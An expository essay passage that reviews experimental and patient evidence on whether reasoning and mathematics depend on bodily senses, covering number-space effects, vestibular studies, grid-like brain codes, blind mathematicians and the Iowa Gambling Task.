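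Other metaphors link one branch of mathematics to another. In one, 7 + 5 becomes the class formed by combining a class of seven things with a class of five. People understand classes as containers, so this part of logic is also based on the experience of putting things in boxes. Lakoff and Núñez suggest that even infinity has a bodily source, because people take the idea of a finished process, such as writing the last of a pile of thank-you cards, and apply it to one that never finishes, such as counting. They can then think of all the whole numbers as a single completed thing.

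Winter and Yoshimi ask whether abstract concepts are impossible without metaphor or whether metaphor only makes them easier to learn and use. They find good evidence that metaphor helps, but no conclusive evidence that it is necessary. Most of the experiments concern simple numbers, so the account of infinity and calculus has little experimental support.

The example of classes gives some reason to doubt the stronger view. If a box holds seven red toys and five round ones, and three toys are both, then the class of toys that are red or round has nine members, not twelve. Someone who notices this can check the metaphor against a grasp of number they already have, though that grasp might come from another metaphor.

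### Old circuits with new work

Neural reuse is a biological counterpart of the theory. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that evolution usually reuses existing brain circuits for new functions, in new combinations, instead of building new ones. He predicted that more recently evolved abilities would use more widely scattered brain regions, because more circuits were available by the time they appeared. Brain-imaging studies fitted this prediction, showing that language uses more scattered regions than vision does.

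The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene applies a related idea to reading and arithmetic. Because these skills are too recent for evolution to have built circuits for them, he thinks they take over circuits that evolved for similar work. In 2009 he and his colleagues trained a program to tell whether people were looking left or right from activity in part of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. Without further training, the program could also distinguish subtraction from addition, which it classified as a look to the right. This suggests that arithmetic and eye movements share some machinery. It does not show that the shared machinery helps with the arithmetic, because the system that controls the eyes might only be responding to a calculation that happens elsewhere.

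### Numbers on the left and right

In the best-known experiment on number and space, people press a left or right key to say whether a number is odd or even. The number's size doesn't affect the answer, yet people tend to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. According to Winter and Yoshimi, researchers have replicated the effect more than a hundred times.

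People also associate numbers with physical size. When asked whether 2 or 8 is larger, they answer faster if the 8 is in bigger type. When they reach for blocks of equal size, they open their hands wider for a block with a larger number on it. *Mental number space in three dimensions* (2015) reviews further evidence that people link numbers with high and low positions and with near and far ones.

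The left-to-right direction is learned, at least in part. The effect runs the other way in Palestinians and Lebanese Arabic speakers, who read from right to left. The direction can also change within minutes. In 1998, Daniel Bächtold and colleagues asked people to imagine the numbers as hours on a clock face, where the small numbers are on the right, and the effect reversed. People may have inherited a readiness to arrange things in space, but they seem able to choose an arrangement that suits the task.

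Winter and Yoshimi report relatively little evidence that the left-right effect is related to mathematical ability, and professional mathematicians don't show it at all. There is better evidence that fingers and tools help. Children who can easily tell their fingers apart by touch tend to be better at mathematics, and children's wrong answers are often off by exactly five, the number of fingers on a hand. Training with an imagined abacus also improves children's mathematics. This shows that a concrete aid can be useful, but because the abacus is a human invention, it doesn't show that arithmetic depends on an evolved sense of space.

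Lincoln Colling and colleagues (2020) found no convincing evidence that merely seeing a small number draws attention to the left. They tested 1,105 people in 17 laboratories, repeating a 2003 experiment in which Martin Fischer and colleagues had reported that people notice a target on the left sooner after seeing a small number. The link between number and space is therefore reliable when people must choose between a left and a right response, but much less so when they only look at a number. It may arise as they prepare the response rather than as they understand the number.

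### Turning the head and stimulating the inner ear

Experiments that move people come closer to testing the sense of balance. *Spatial cognition, body representation and affective processes* (Mast, Preuss and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Tobias Loetscher and colleagues in which people called out random numbers while turning their heads. They produced smaller numbers when they turned left than right. Turning the head also moves the neck and the eyes, so Matthias Hartmann and colleagues moved people's whole bodies sideways in the dark. The numbers shifted in a similar way, which suggests that signals from the inner ear were enough to cause the shift.

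The influence also works in reverse. Thinking about small numbers made it easier for people to detect that they were rotating to the left, and thinking about large numbers did the same for rotation to the right. Thinking about time is also linked to movement, since people processed words about the future faster while moving forwards than backwards.

Mast and colleagues propose that the vestibular sense helps to direct attention and has no special connection with number. Experiments with dots on a screen have shown that movement to the left shifts attention to the left. If someone is picturing numbers in a row with the small ones on the left, the small ones then come to mind more easily. The random-number experiments also demonstrate only a bias in what comes to mind, not a contribution to reasoning, because there is no right answer when choosing a random number.

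Researchers can also stimulate the vestibular sense while the head stays still, by running water into the ear canal or passing a weak current to the vestibular nerve. Falconer and Mast (2012), in *Balancing the Mind*, gave people spatial problems during real and sham stimulation. Real stimulation made them faster at imagining turns of their whole body, especially turns in the direction the stimulation suggested. It made no difference when they imagined turning a hand or a letter.

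This is causal evidence for the use claim, because performance changed when the researchers changed the signal, but it is narrow. If the inner ear did not help people imagine a rotating letter, it is hard to see why it would help them solve an equation. Other studies have found broader effects on memory and mental imagery, but Mast and colleagues say that the findings do not yet form a coherent picture. One difficulty is that people may solve the same problem in different ways. When volunteers imagined walking, for example, their visual areas became more active and some vestibular areas became less so, perhaps because they pictured the view instead of feeling the motion.

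Fuchs (2018) makes a much larger claim in *Dancing with Gravity*, an opinion article that describes bodily awareness as a mainstay of intellectual reasoning. He argues that the vestibular system is so old that the brain has very probably come to depend on it. The nervous system may well depend on it for posture and eye movements, but its age is not evidence that logic does too. A direct test of Johnson's theory would disturb people's balance while they solved equations or judged evidence, and compare the effect with that on equally hard problems that people are unlikely to think about in terms of balance. Even a clear result would come from people who had been balancing all their lives. Finding out whether anyone could learn to reason without that experience would require studies of people born without a working sense of balance.

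### The action-sentence effect

Conceptual metaphor belongs to a wider family of theories in which people understand language partly by re-creating movements, sights and feelings. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported what became some of the best-known evidence for these theories. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body after reading "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9 per cent of the average response time. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* notes that the effect also appeared with abstract sentences, which made it seem relevant to abstract thought.

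Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a much larger test, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021). The team published its plan before collecting data, and analysed results from 1,278 people in 18 laboratories. They decided in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory. The table gives the average time that the 903 native English speakers, tested in 12 laboratories, took to begin moving.

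| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the reader | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The average time was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, including the six that tested people whose first language was not English.

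*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, replies that in almost every laboratory the results form two humps, one for people who were faster when the directions matched and one for people who were slower. It also notes that the procedure was complicated, since people had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. Two opposite effects could cancel out in the average, but the original prediction was that people would be faster, and a theory that allows either result needs to predict beforehand who will show which.

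Even a reliable effect would have had a simpler explanation. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences end with words such as "to you" or "to Andy", so people might react to those words without re-creating the whole event. Morey and colleagues caution that their result counts against one kind of experiment, and that other evidence, including brain recordings, links language with movement. However, the motor activity in those recordings may not help anyone understand the sentence.

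### Training spatial skill

If mathematics draws on spatial ability, people who improve at spatial tasks should also improve at mathematics. The correlation between spatial and mathematical ability is well established, and Fuchs cites research in which children's spatial sense predicted their scores on standard mathematics tests. The correlation alone proves little, since a general ability could raise both scores.

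Trials of spatial training are more informative. Zachary Hawes and colleagues (2022) pooled 29 controlled studies of exercises such as mentally rotating shapes or building with blocks. On average, training raised mathematics scores by 0.28 standard deviations more than the control conditions did, enough to move an average pupil to about the 61st percentile. Training with physical objects worked better than computer training, and the gains were larger for mathematics that resembled the exercises.

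These trials provide the best behavioural evidence that spatial thinking contributes to mathematics, because they show that spatial training can improve mathematical performance. The mechanism is uncertain, however. Studies with larger spatial gains did not have larger mathematical gains, which would be surprising if better spatial ability alone explained the mathematical gains. The lessons may also have taught children to draw diagrams or look for patterns. And a modest improvement in children who can already do mathematics does not show whether spatial ability is necessary for mathematics.

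### Grid cells and the six-fold signal

Brain recordings suggest a more specific version of the claim that people think about concepts as if they were places. This version depends on grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. A place cell usually fires when an animal is in one spot, whereas a grid cell fires at many spots, spaced across the floor like the centres of honeycomb cells. Neuroscientists first described grid cells in rats in 2005 and have since found them in bats, monkeys and human surgical patients. They probably help an animal keep track of its position as it moves.

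Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) cannot pick out single cells. It measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue, each with a great many cells. In 2010 Christian Doeller and colleagues found a way round the problem. As Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) explain in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, neighbouring grid cells fire at different spots but their grids point the same way. Movement along one of the grid's axes might therefore produce a different total signal from movement between two axes. The axes are 60 degrees apart, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel goes through a full circle:

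signal = average + A × cos[6(θ − φ)]

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid and A is the strength of the effect. The signal is highest when θ − φ is 0, 60 or 120 degrees, where the cosine is 1, and lowest at 30 or 90 degrees, where the cosine is −1. Researchers don't know φ in advance, so they usually estimate it from half the data and use the other half to test whether the pattern holds. They also look for five-fold or seven-fold patterns, which should be absent if grid cells are responsible.

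Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for this signal in people who were not moving through a place, even in imagination. They showed people drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could change length. Each bird corresponds to a point on a map, with leg length on one axis and neck length on the other, so a bird that changes shape traces a path. Nobody told the participants about a map. They learned only that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol that went with the bird it would become.

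The signal followed the six-fold pattern as the direction of change varied. If a person's grid lines up with changes in leg length alone, the signal is high when only the legs grow, low when only the neck grows, and high when the neck grows about 1.7 times as fast as the legs. If the brain only registered how fast each part was growing, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern. The pattern appeared in a set of regions much like those active in navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

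This result is the strongest single reason to think that a spatial code has a part in conceptual thought, but it has several limits. Legs and necks have lengths, so the "concept" in the experiment was partly spatial. The task also had two smoothly varying dimensions, which suit a flat map, while an idea such as justice has no obvious dimensions. Finally, the entorhinal cortex is unusually difficult to image. According to Constantinescu's note on the brain map, *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain* (2016), the team cleaned the data from that region with a separate procedure and merged the result with the rest of the map.

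### How well the finding has held up

Other teams have since reported the six-fold signal in a wide range of tasks. *Hexadirectional coding of visual space* (2018) found it as people's eyes followed a moving target. *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* found it in the entorhinal cortex as people altered two features of unfamiliar objects called Greebles until they matched a target. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports a similar result for a search among molecules. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports one for values that changed over time, and *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* reports one for combinations of actions and their outcomes.

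The evidence for maps of people is weaker. In *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, participants judged characters on two social dimensions and chose partners for future cooperation. The researchers describe their evidence for a grid-like signal as incomplete.

Researchers have not found the six-fold pattern in every two-dimensional space they have tested. Vowels can be placed in such a space because the openness of the mouth and the position of the tongue largely determine which vowel a listener hears. Kaya and colleagues played Italian speakers 30 artificial sounds that glided across this space in different directions, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They found no six-fold pattern, and the recordings seemed to reflect the phonetic features of the vowels. Scalp electrodes pick up little from deep regions such as the entorhinal cortex,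 so the experiment could have missed a signal there.

*The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* reports an experiment in which people compared the meanings of words that differed along set dimensions. Regions of the parietal cortex involved in navigation responded less when the same direction of change was repeated, which suggests that they encode the direction. The code did not have the six-fold pattern of a grid code, so the brain can apparently represent relations between concepts in a space-like way without a grid.

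The grid-like signal has also been absent in tasks about real or virtual places, where we should most expect it. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* did not find it in the entorhinal cortex when 45 people retraced routes they had watched someone else take. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, scanned 110 people as a program moved them through a virtual room, and found no reliable signal even in the younger participants. Another team had already failed to find it with the same task. Kransberg and colleagues suspect the signal was missing because participants did not control their own movement, since grid cells in rodents fire less regularly when someone moves the animal. But participants in the bird experiment were also sitting still, so it is not obvious why moving through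 a virtual room should require more activity than moving through an imaginary map of birds.

Nobody knows exactly how grid cells would produce the signal. Some grid cells also fire more during travel in certain directions, and those directions may line up with the grid. Alternatively, movement along an axis of the grid may repeatedly pass through the same cells' firing spots, which tires the cells and changes their response. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* used simulations to study how grid cells could produce such a pattern. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* argues that single-cell recordings are needed to confirm that grid cells serve abstract tasks, because fMRI does not measure the firing of neurons directly.

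### Whether people use the map

A study of emotion shows how hard it is to establish that thought uses a map found in the brain. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) scanned 18 people who watched faces change expression or read pairs of phrases about emotional situations. The researchers placed every face and phrase on a map of valence and arousal, so that a change from calm to angry became a path across it. They found a six-fold signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, but none in the entorhinal cortex. A grid orientation they estimated from the phrases also predicted responses to the faces, so the signal probably did not depend on how the pictures looked.

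The signal was about as strong when people's judgements agreed with the group's ratings as when they did not. Ma and Kragel take this as a sign of a stable map that doesn't depend on any particular decision. We would also expect this result if people made their judgements without using the grid. With only 18 participants, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In the same brain region, signals that reflected the distance between two emotions did predict people's judgements, which is better evidence that people used something map-like.

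*A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer*, from 2025, raises a similar doubt. People learned a task and then had to apply what they knew after the researchers rotated its layout. A grid-like signal in the parietal cortex rotated too, but only after people's behaviour had adapted. The signal therefore probably didn't enable them to use the new layout, though it may have helped them retain what they had learned.

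The memory patient H.M. lost most of his entorhinal cortex in surgery, yet his IQ afterward was above average. The entorhinal grid is therefore not necessary for ordinary reasoning with concepts a person already has. H.M. was 27 at the time, so his case doesn't show whether a child would need the region to form those concepts. The grid-like signals in other parts of the brain may not depend on the entorhinal cortex.

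### Maps of space or maps of relations

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a code which also serves navigation is a spatial code. But Timothy Behrens, who took part in the bird study, suggests with Muller and colleagues in *What Is a Cognitive Map?* that the maps found in navigation may be one instance of a general way of organising knowledge. On this view, the brain records how things relate to one another, and places happen to have very regular relations. Someone thinking about birds or prices would be using the same machinery that serves navigation, not borrowing a sense of space.

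Mok and Love's general-purpose clustering model shows that this is possible, and there is some evidence that it happens. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, people learned two networks of connections with the same structure but different objects. If a bed occupied one position in the first network and a ring occupied the equivalent position in the second, the medial prefrontal cortex responded less to the ring when it came right after the bed, as if the same object had appeared twice.

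In a 2017 study, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues recorded from single cells in rats trained to change the pitch of a tone with a joystick until it reached a target. Some cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, including some that acted as place cells or grid cells when the rat explored a room. Since pitch is not spatial and rats do not use spatial metaphors, the simplest explanation is that this circuit was never only for space.

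Grid cells are also less suited to measuring space in general than they first seemed. The Bernstein Network, a German organisation for computational neuroscience, reports that when animals moved in three dimensions, the cells' firing no longer formed a regular pattern across the whole space. The firing spots became spheres, packed like marbles in a box, with order only between neighbours. If the same is true of concepts, most of which vary in more than two ways, a six-fold signal may appear only in experiments that reduce the concepts to two dimensions.

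The general reading leaves open how the hippocampus and its neighbours evolved. Selection may have favoured the circuit mainly because it helped animals find their way, even if it could handle other relations from the start. Recordings from living brains cannot show which of its uses mattered most to distant ancestors. Such a map also would not need to have evolved, since language models develop map-like codes as they learn from text, without ever having moved through a room.

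## Reasoning in people born blind or without a working sense of balance

People who are good at spatial tasks tend to be good at mathematics, but nearly all the people studied to establish that correlation can see and have a working sense of balance. People who lack one of those senses provide a better test of whether humans need it for mathematics.

The test has limits. Another sense may supply the same information, and the lost sense may have worked for some years or still work a little. Poor reasoning may come from the anxiety or fatigue that many illnesses cause. People with the right kind of loss are also rare, so samples are small.

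### Expert mathematicians with and without sight

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) used fMRI to scan 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities academics. Participants heard short statements and had four seconds to judge each as true, false or meaningless. Most of the statements were about advanced mathematics, and the rest were about history and nature. The mathematicians judged 63 per cent of the mathematical statements correctly and 65 per cent of the others. The humanities academics did about as well on general knowledge (64 per cent) but got only 37 per cent of the mathematical statements right, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

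When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal cortex), the lower part of the temporal lobes and parts of the prefrontal cortex. The pattern was much the same for algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. The active areas hardly overlapped with those that respond to language, but they overlapped with those that became active when people did simple subtractions or looked at numerals. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics draws on circuits that first served number and space. Their scans tested only number, and for space they rely on earlier studies that found activity in similar areas.

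These areas also respond to difficult problems of many other kinds, so they might belong to a general-purpose mechanism. Amalric and Dehaene object that even the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest general-knowledge ones. But a question about debtors in ancient Greece mostly tests memory, whereas participants had to work out the mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene also suggest that the network is used for flexible, abstract and novel reasoning. If so, we can't tell from the scans whether people have extended a sense of number to topology or have a general reasoning ability that they also use for numbers.

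Many mathematicians believe that they think in images. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) quotes Einstein, who said that the elements of his thought were "of visual and muscular type". If mathematical concepts come from visual experience, blind mathematicians should use different brain areas from sighted ones, perhaps those for touch or hearing. The researchers gave the same statements to three blind men and then tested them on simpler mathematics, including school geometry.

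| | Lost his sight | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge | Simple geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician A | between ages 3 and 10 | 67% | 63% | 100% |
| Mathematician B | at age 11 | 79% | 73% | 88% |
| Mathematician C | before birth | 44% | 64% | 83% |
| Sighted mathematicians (average) | – | 63% | 65% | 80% |

A teaches arithmetic and geometry at a leading French university. At school he did all his mathematics in his head because he found mathematical Braille so awkward. B made a major breakthrough in a branch of geometry. Both showed activity in the same network as the sighted mathematicians. C, who was born without eyes, did so for the simpler statements but showed little activity for the advanced ones. His score on the advanced statements amounts to 32 right answers out of 72, where guessing would give about 24.

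C had less mathematical training than the others, which may explain his low score, but he was also the only one who had never seen. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn advanced mathematics after losing their sight and still use the usual brain areas, but weaker evidence that the brains of people who have never seen develop the same way for advanced mathematics.

There is clearer historical evidence that people can reason well without sight. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind in his first year, held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge in the eighteenth century and lectured there on lenses and rainbows. Bernard Morin, a blind French geometer, constructed a way of turning a sphere inside out. An infant might conceivably get something essential from a few months of vision, but there is no particular reason to think so.

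### Number in people born blind

Larger studies of people born blind have used simpler mathematics. *Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking in blindness* (Kanjlia, 2018) reports an experiment that Kanjlia and her colleagues first published in 2016. They scanned 17 people born blind and 19 blindfolded sighted people. Participants heard two equations, such as 7 − 2 = x and 6 − 1 = x, and decided whether x was the same in both. For comparison, they also judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

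The two groups were equally accurate and fast. In both, the intraparietal sulcus was more active for equations than for sentences, and harder equations increased its activity further. Seven of the blind participants could detect some light, but none had ever seen colours, shapes or motion.

The equal scores are weak evidence about the average blind person, because 15 of the 17 blind participants had university degrees and the researchers had excluded four other blind people whose answers were too inaccurate. This selection would be a serious flaw in a study of how blindness affects mathematics in general. It matters much less here, because even a selected group can show that people born blind can do arithmetic.

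*Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) also describes another experiment, in which 24 people born blind and 15 sighted people heard two series of tones, played to prevent counting, and said which had more. The comparisons ranged from 16 tones versus 8 to 16 versus 15. Blind people were about as precise as sighted people. They also did about as well on timed subtraction, getting 67 per cent correct compared with 60 per cent for sighted people.

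Kanjlia found no sign that blind people reached the same scores as sighted people by using better memory to make up for a weaker grasp of number. Blind people do tend to have better memories for spoken material, but arithmetic scores were related to memory to about the same extent in both groups.

The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that blind children also do as well as sighted children, or better, at counting and mental arithmetic, even though they are less likely to count on their fingers. Fingers may help sighted children learn arithmetic, but children can evidently learn it with little use of them.

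### What happens to the visual cortex

The one difference between blind and sighted participants was that both Kanjlia's blind participants and the blind mathematicians showed activity in the occipital cortex during mathematics. This region, at the back of the brain, normally processes vision. In Kanjlia's study, one part of it responded to equations and a neighbouring part to sentences.

Amalric and colleagues consider whether mental imagery explains the extra activity in their blind mathematicians. Sighted mathematicians also said they could picture many of the statements, yet they did not show this activity. The brain may instead have reused the region's map-like layout for diagrams and shapes, or given the region a completely new function. The study had only three blind participants, with very different histories, so it could not determine which explanation is right.

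In later work, Kanjlia did not find the same response to number in the visual cortex of people who went blind as adults, which supports the idea that the change of function happens early in life. If tissue that evolved for sight can take up arithmetic in a child who cannot see, evolution has not fixed the function of each part of the cortex very tightly. This gives some support to the view that the brain consists largely of general learning machinery. However, Kanjlia also found that even in sighted people, the part of the visual cortex that responds to number in blind people is somewhat more closely connected with number areas than with language areas. Inherited wiring may therefore influence which new function each part takes on. The scans also do not show that blind people need the extra activity to calculate.

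### Losing sight and losing space

People who have never seen still have a sense of space. They can feel the shape of a cup and the arrangement of dots in Braille, hear the direction of a voice, and learn the distance to a door by walking to it. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* notes that people blind from an early age have typically done about as well as sighted people on spatial tests. Blind people tend to rely on words or remembered movements, while sighted people picture the scene.

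In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, 19 people who lost their sight before age five and 19 sighted people imagined walking from one number to another inside a large clock face, then said whether a third number was on their left or right. They also did mental arithmetic. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between the groups on either task, although the grid-like brain signal was different in the blind group. The usual form of that signal is therefore not needed for imagining a route or doing simple sums.

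Blind people also link numbers to positions in space, so the association does not come from vision alone. Salillas, Graná and colleagues (2009) report in *Numbers in the Blind's “Eye”* that blind and sighted people organise numbers in a similar way. Numbers shifted attention in both groups, but the shift appeared in an early, sensory brain response in sighted people and in a later, more cognitive one in blind people.

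Some spatial abilities do suffer in people with little or no sight. In *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability*, people explored a solid by touch and then tried to identify the shape of a slice through it. Those blind from an early age did worse, probably because they had trouble relating the solid to the slice, though memory demands may also have contributed. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports that visually impaired children represent numbers differently, and cites evidence that poor sight can make it harder to judge the distance of a sound or take another viewpoint. Such difficulties are compatible with good arithmetic, because a child who pictures numbers unusually, or not at all, may still add them correctly.

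These studies refute the claim that humans need sight for mathematics. They do not test whether humans need a representation of space for it, because everyone studied had at least some representation of space. It is hard to see how researchers could test a person who had none, since that person could not find a key to press or tell one Braille letter from another.

### Thinking after vestibular loss

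Evidence about the sense of balance comes mainly from patients with balance disorders, many of whom report trouble thinking. *Cognition in vestibular disorders* (2024), a review in Frontiers in Neurology, reports that up to 60 per cent of these patients have cognitive problems, such as difficulty concentrating, finding words or doing two things at once. Tests most often find problems with spatial memory, navigation and mental rotation, and less often with attention, short-term memory, arithmetic, and the planning and control of thought. The review seldom gives a measure of how severe these problems are, so it is difficult to tell how much they would affect everyday reasoning.

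A stroke in the brain's balance pathways can damage other functions directly, so patients with disorders of the inner ear or its nerve are a better test of how losing the sense of balance affects cognition. Their cognitive problems are mostly spatial. People who have lost vestibular function on both sides have trouble finding their way more consistently than those who have lost it on one side, and their hippocampus also tends to have shrunk more. Both effects are greater when the loss on both sides is more severe. This pattern is good evidence that the inner ear contributes to navigation, and it fits the finding that stimulating the inner ear helps healthy people imagine turning their bodies.

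The evidence on number is much thinner. The review describes a study by Moser and colleagues of 20 people with vestibular neuritis, a disorder of the inner ear's balance nerve. They did worse than healthy people on a mathematics test but responded normally on a task measuring their grasp of number size, probably because they had difficulty keeping track of intermediate results. For example, someone adding 48 and 27 mentally may forget the 15 from the units while adding the tens. This difficulty would affect many kinds of mental work, and it doesn't suggest that equations depend on a sense of balance.

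Healthy people usually stand without thinking about it, but patients who have lost their sense of balance may have to concentrate on not falling, leaving less attention for other things. Experiments in which people do a balancing exercise and a mental task at the same time have found that the two interfere, although the results vary. If adapting to the loss takes mental effort, as one version of this idea holds, patients who have adapted well and feel less dizzy should do worse on mental tests than those who have adapted badly.

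Hearing loss is another possible cause, because the organs of hearing and balance are both in the inner ear and often fail together. The review cites Smith's analysis of 19 studies that took hearing into account. At least some of the cognitive effects, mostly spatial ones, still seemed to come from the vestibular loss. In a later study, patients with loss of balance on both sides but no hearing loss still had trouble doing a mental and a physical task together, though the link between balance loss and this trouble was stronger in patients who also had hearing loss.

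The effects of mood are harder to separate from those of the vestibular disorder itself. Anxiety and depression are common in people with vestibular disorders, and both can impair attention and working memory even in people whose balance is normal. Dizziness can also cause anxiety, which can make the dizziness worse. *Cognition in vestibular disorders* concludes only that the cognitive problems could be both psychological and vestibular in origin. One study found no difference in cognitive performance between healthy people and people with vestibular migraine or Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that causes vertigo and hearing loss, although those with migraine reported more anxiety.

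### Losing balance early or late

The disorders in these studies mostly begin in adulthood, after people have learned to walk, count and argue, so the studies can show what happens to already developed reasoning when the vestibular signal fails. Spatial memory seems to suffer most, and some patients seem to calculate less well. These results give no good reason to think that adults need the vestibular sense to keep reasoning about abstract subjects.

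They can't show whether a child needs a sense of balance to learn to reason. Some children are born with neither hearing nor working balance organs, and at least one of them has very probably mastered algebra.

A child who understood equality and justice without a vestibular sense would count against the claim that humans need that sense to understand them, but not against Johnson's theory that people understand them through the experience of balancing. Children without a vestibular sense generally still learn to stand and walk, though often late, because they can see when they are tilting and feel through their muscles and joints how their weight is distributed. They wobble and fall more than other children, so they have plenty of experience of balance without the organ that evolved for it.

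## Experiments and patient studies on feeling in reasoning

Some people do mathematics without sight, but nobody has found a person who reasons normally without valence, the sense that some things are better than others. Researchers therefore study people whose emotions or bodily reactions are weaker than usual, and run experiments that change how a thought feels.

Valence could contribute to reasoning in at least three ways. Before the student solves 3x + 5 = 20, she has to choose between working on it and going out. While she works, something has to make her drop bad ideas, pursue good ones and eventually stop. When she arrives at 5, she may accept the answer because it feels right. The best-known experiments study the first of these, choosing between actions, which is the furthest from abstract thought.

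### Somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to study the role of feeling in reasoning through patients such as EVR, who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex after a brain tumour. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), EVR could no longer plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners, yet his scores on laboratory tests of memory, attention and reasoning were normal or better. He also had difficulty expressing and experiencing emotion, which Damasio suspected was the cause of his bad decisions.

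According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the body reacts to each option a person considers, and the brain uses the reaction as a rough sign of how good or bad the option is. People can then discard the worst options immediately and think carefully about the rest. The body does not have to react every time, because the brain can simulate the expected reaction in what Damasio calls the "as-if loop". If he is right, valence helps people avoid the combinatorial explosion that Cosmides and Tooby describe by leaving fewer possibilities to reason about.

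### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory in Iowa tested the idea with a card game. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, and try to win as much money as they can. They win money on every card but also lose money on some. Players do not know how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
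| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to favour C and D and to sweat more when they were about to take a card from A or B. The patients did not develop this sweating response. They went on choosing the bad decks, even the half who had worked out which ones were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without these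 signals knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the players had known more than they said. The original questions were vague, such as "Tell me how you feel about this game." Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions apparently hadn't taught anyone how to play.

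After 20 cards, most students who got the detailed questions already favoured one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Their answers tended to identify the best decks more reliably than their choices did. Maia and McClelland claim only that the students' choices can be explained without unconscious signals, not that this knowledge caused them. They also point out that the original finding about players who had no idea which decks were good was not statistically significant.

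The Iowa researchers replied that their hypothesis was essentially that emotion helps people decide, whether or not they are aware of it. Dunn and colleagues object that this makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making. The reply still matters for the wider question about valence, because a player who says that deck B is bad has already given it a value. The students' knowledge is evidence that people do not need an early warning from the body, but it is not evidence that they can decide without some measure of better and worse.

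### What the sweating means

Players may have sweated before choosing decks A or B because the stakes were higher, not because those decks were bad. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the game so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that somatic markers can be positive as well as negative. If so, a player cannot tell from sweating alone whether to take a card or avoid it, and something else has to mark the choice as good or bad.

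Sweating also seems to depend on conscious thought. John Hinson and colleagues (2002) asked people to keep a string of digits in mind while playing a harder version of the game. These people played worse than those with nothing to remember, and their warning responses were weaker.

Not everyone who learns the game shows the response. Crone and colleagues (2004) gave a modified version to 96 students, and only the best-performing third sweated more before choosing bad decks, though the middle third also learned to play successfully. Drucaroff, Kievit and colleagues (2011), in *Higher autonomic activation predicts better performance in Iowa Gambling Task*, report a result more favourable to Damasio, but bodily arousal could accompany good play without causing it.

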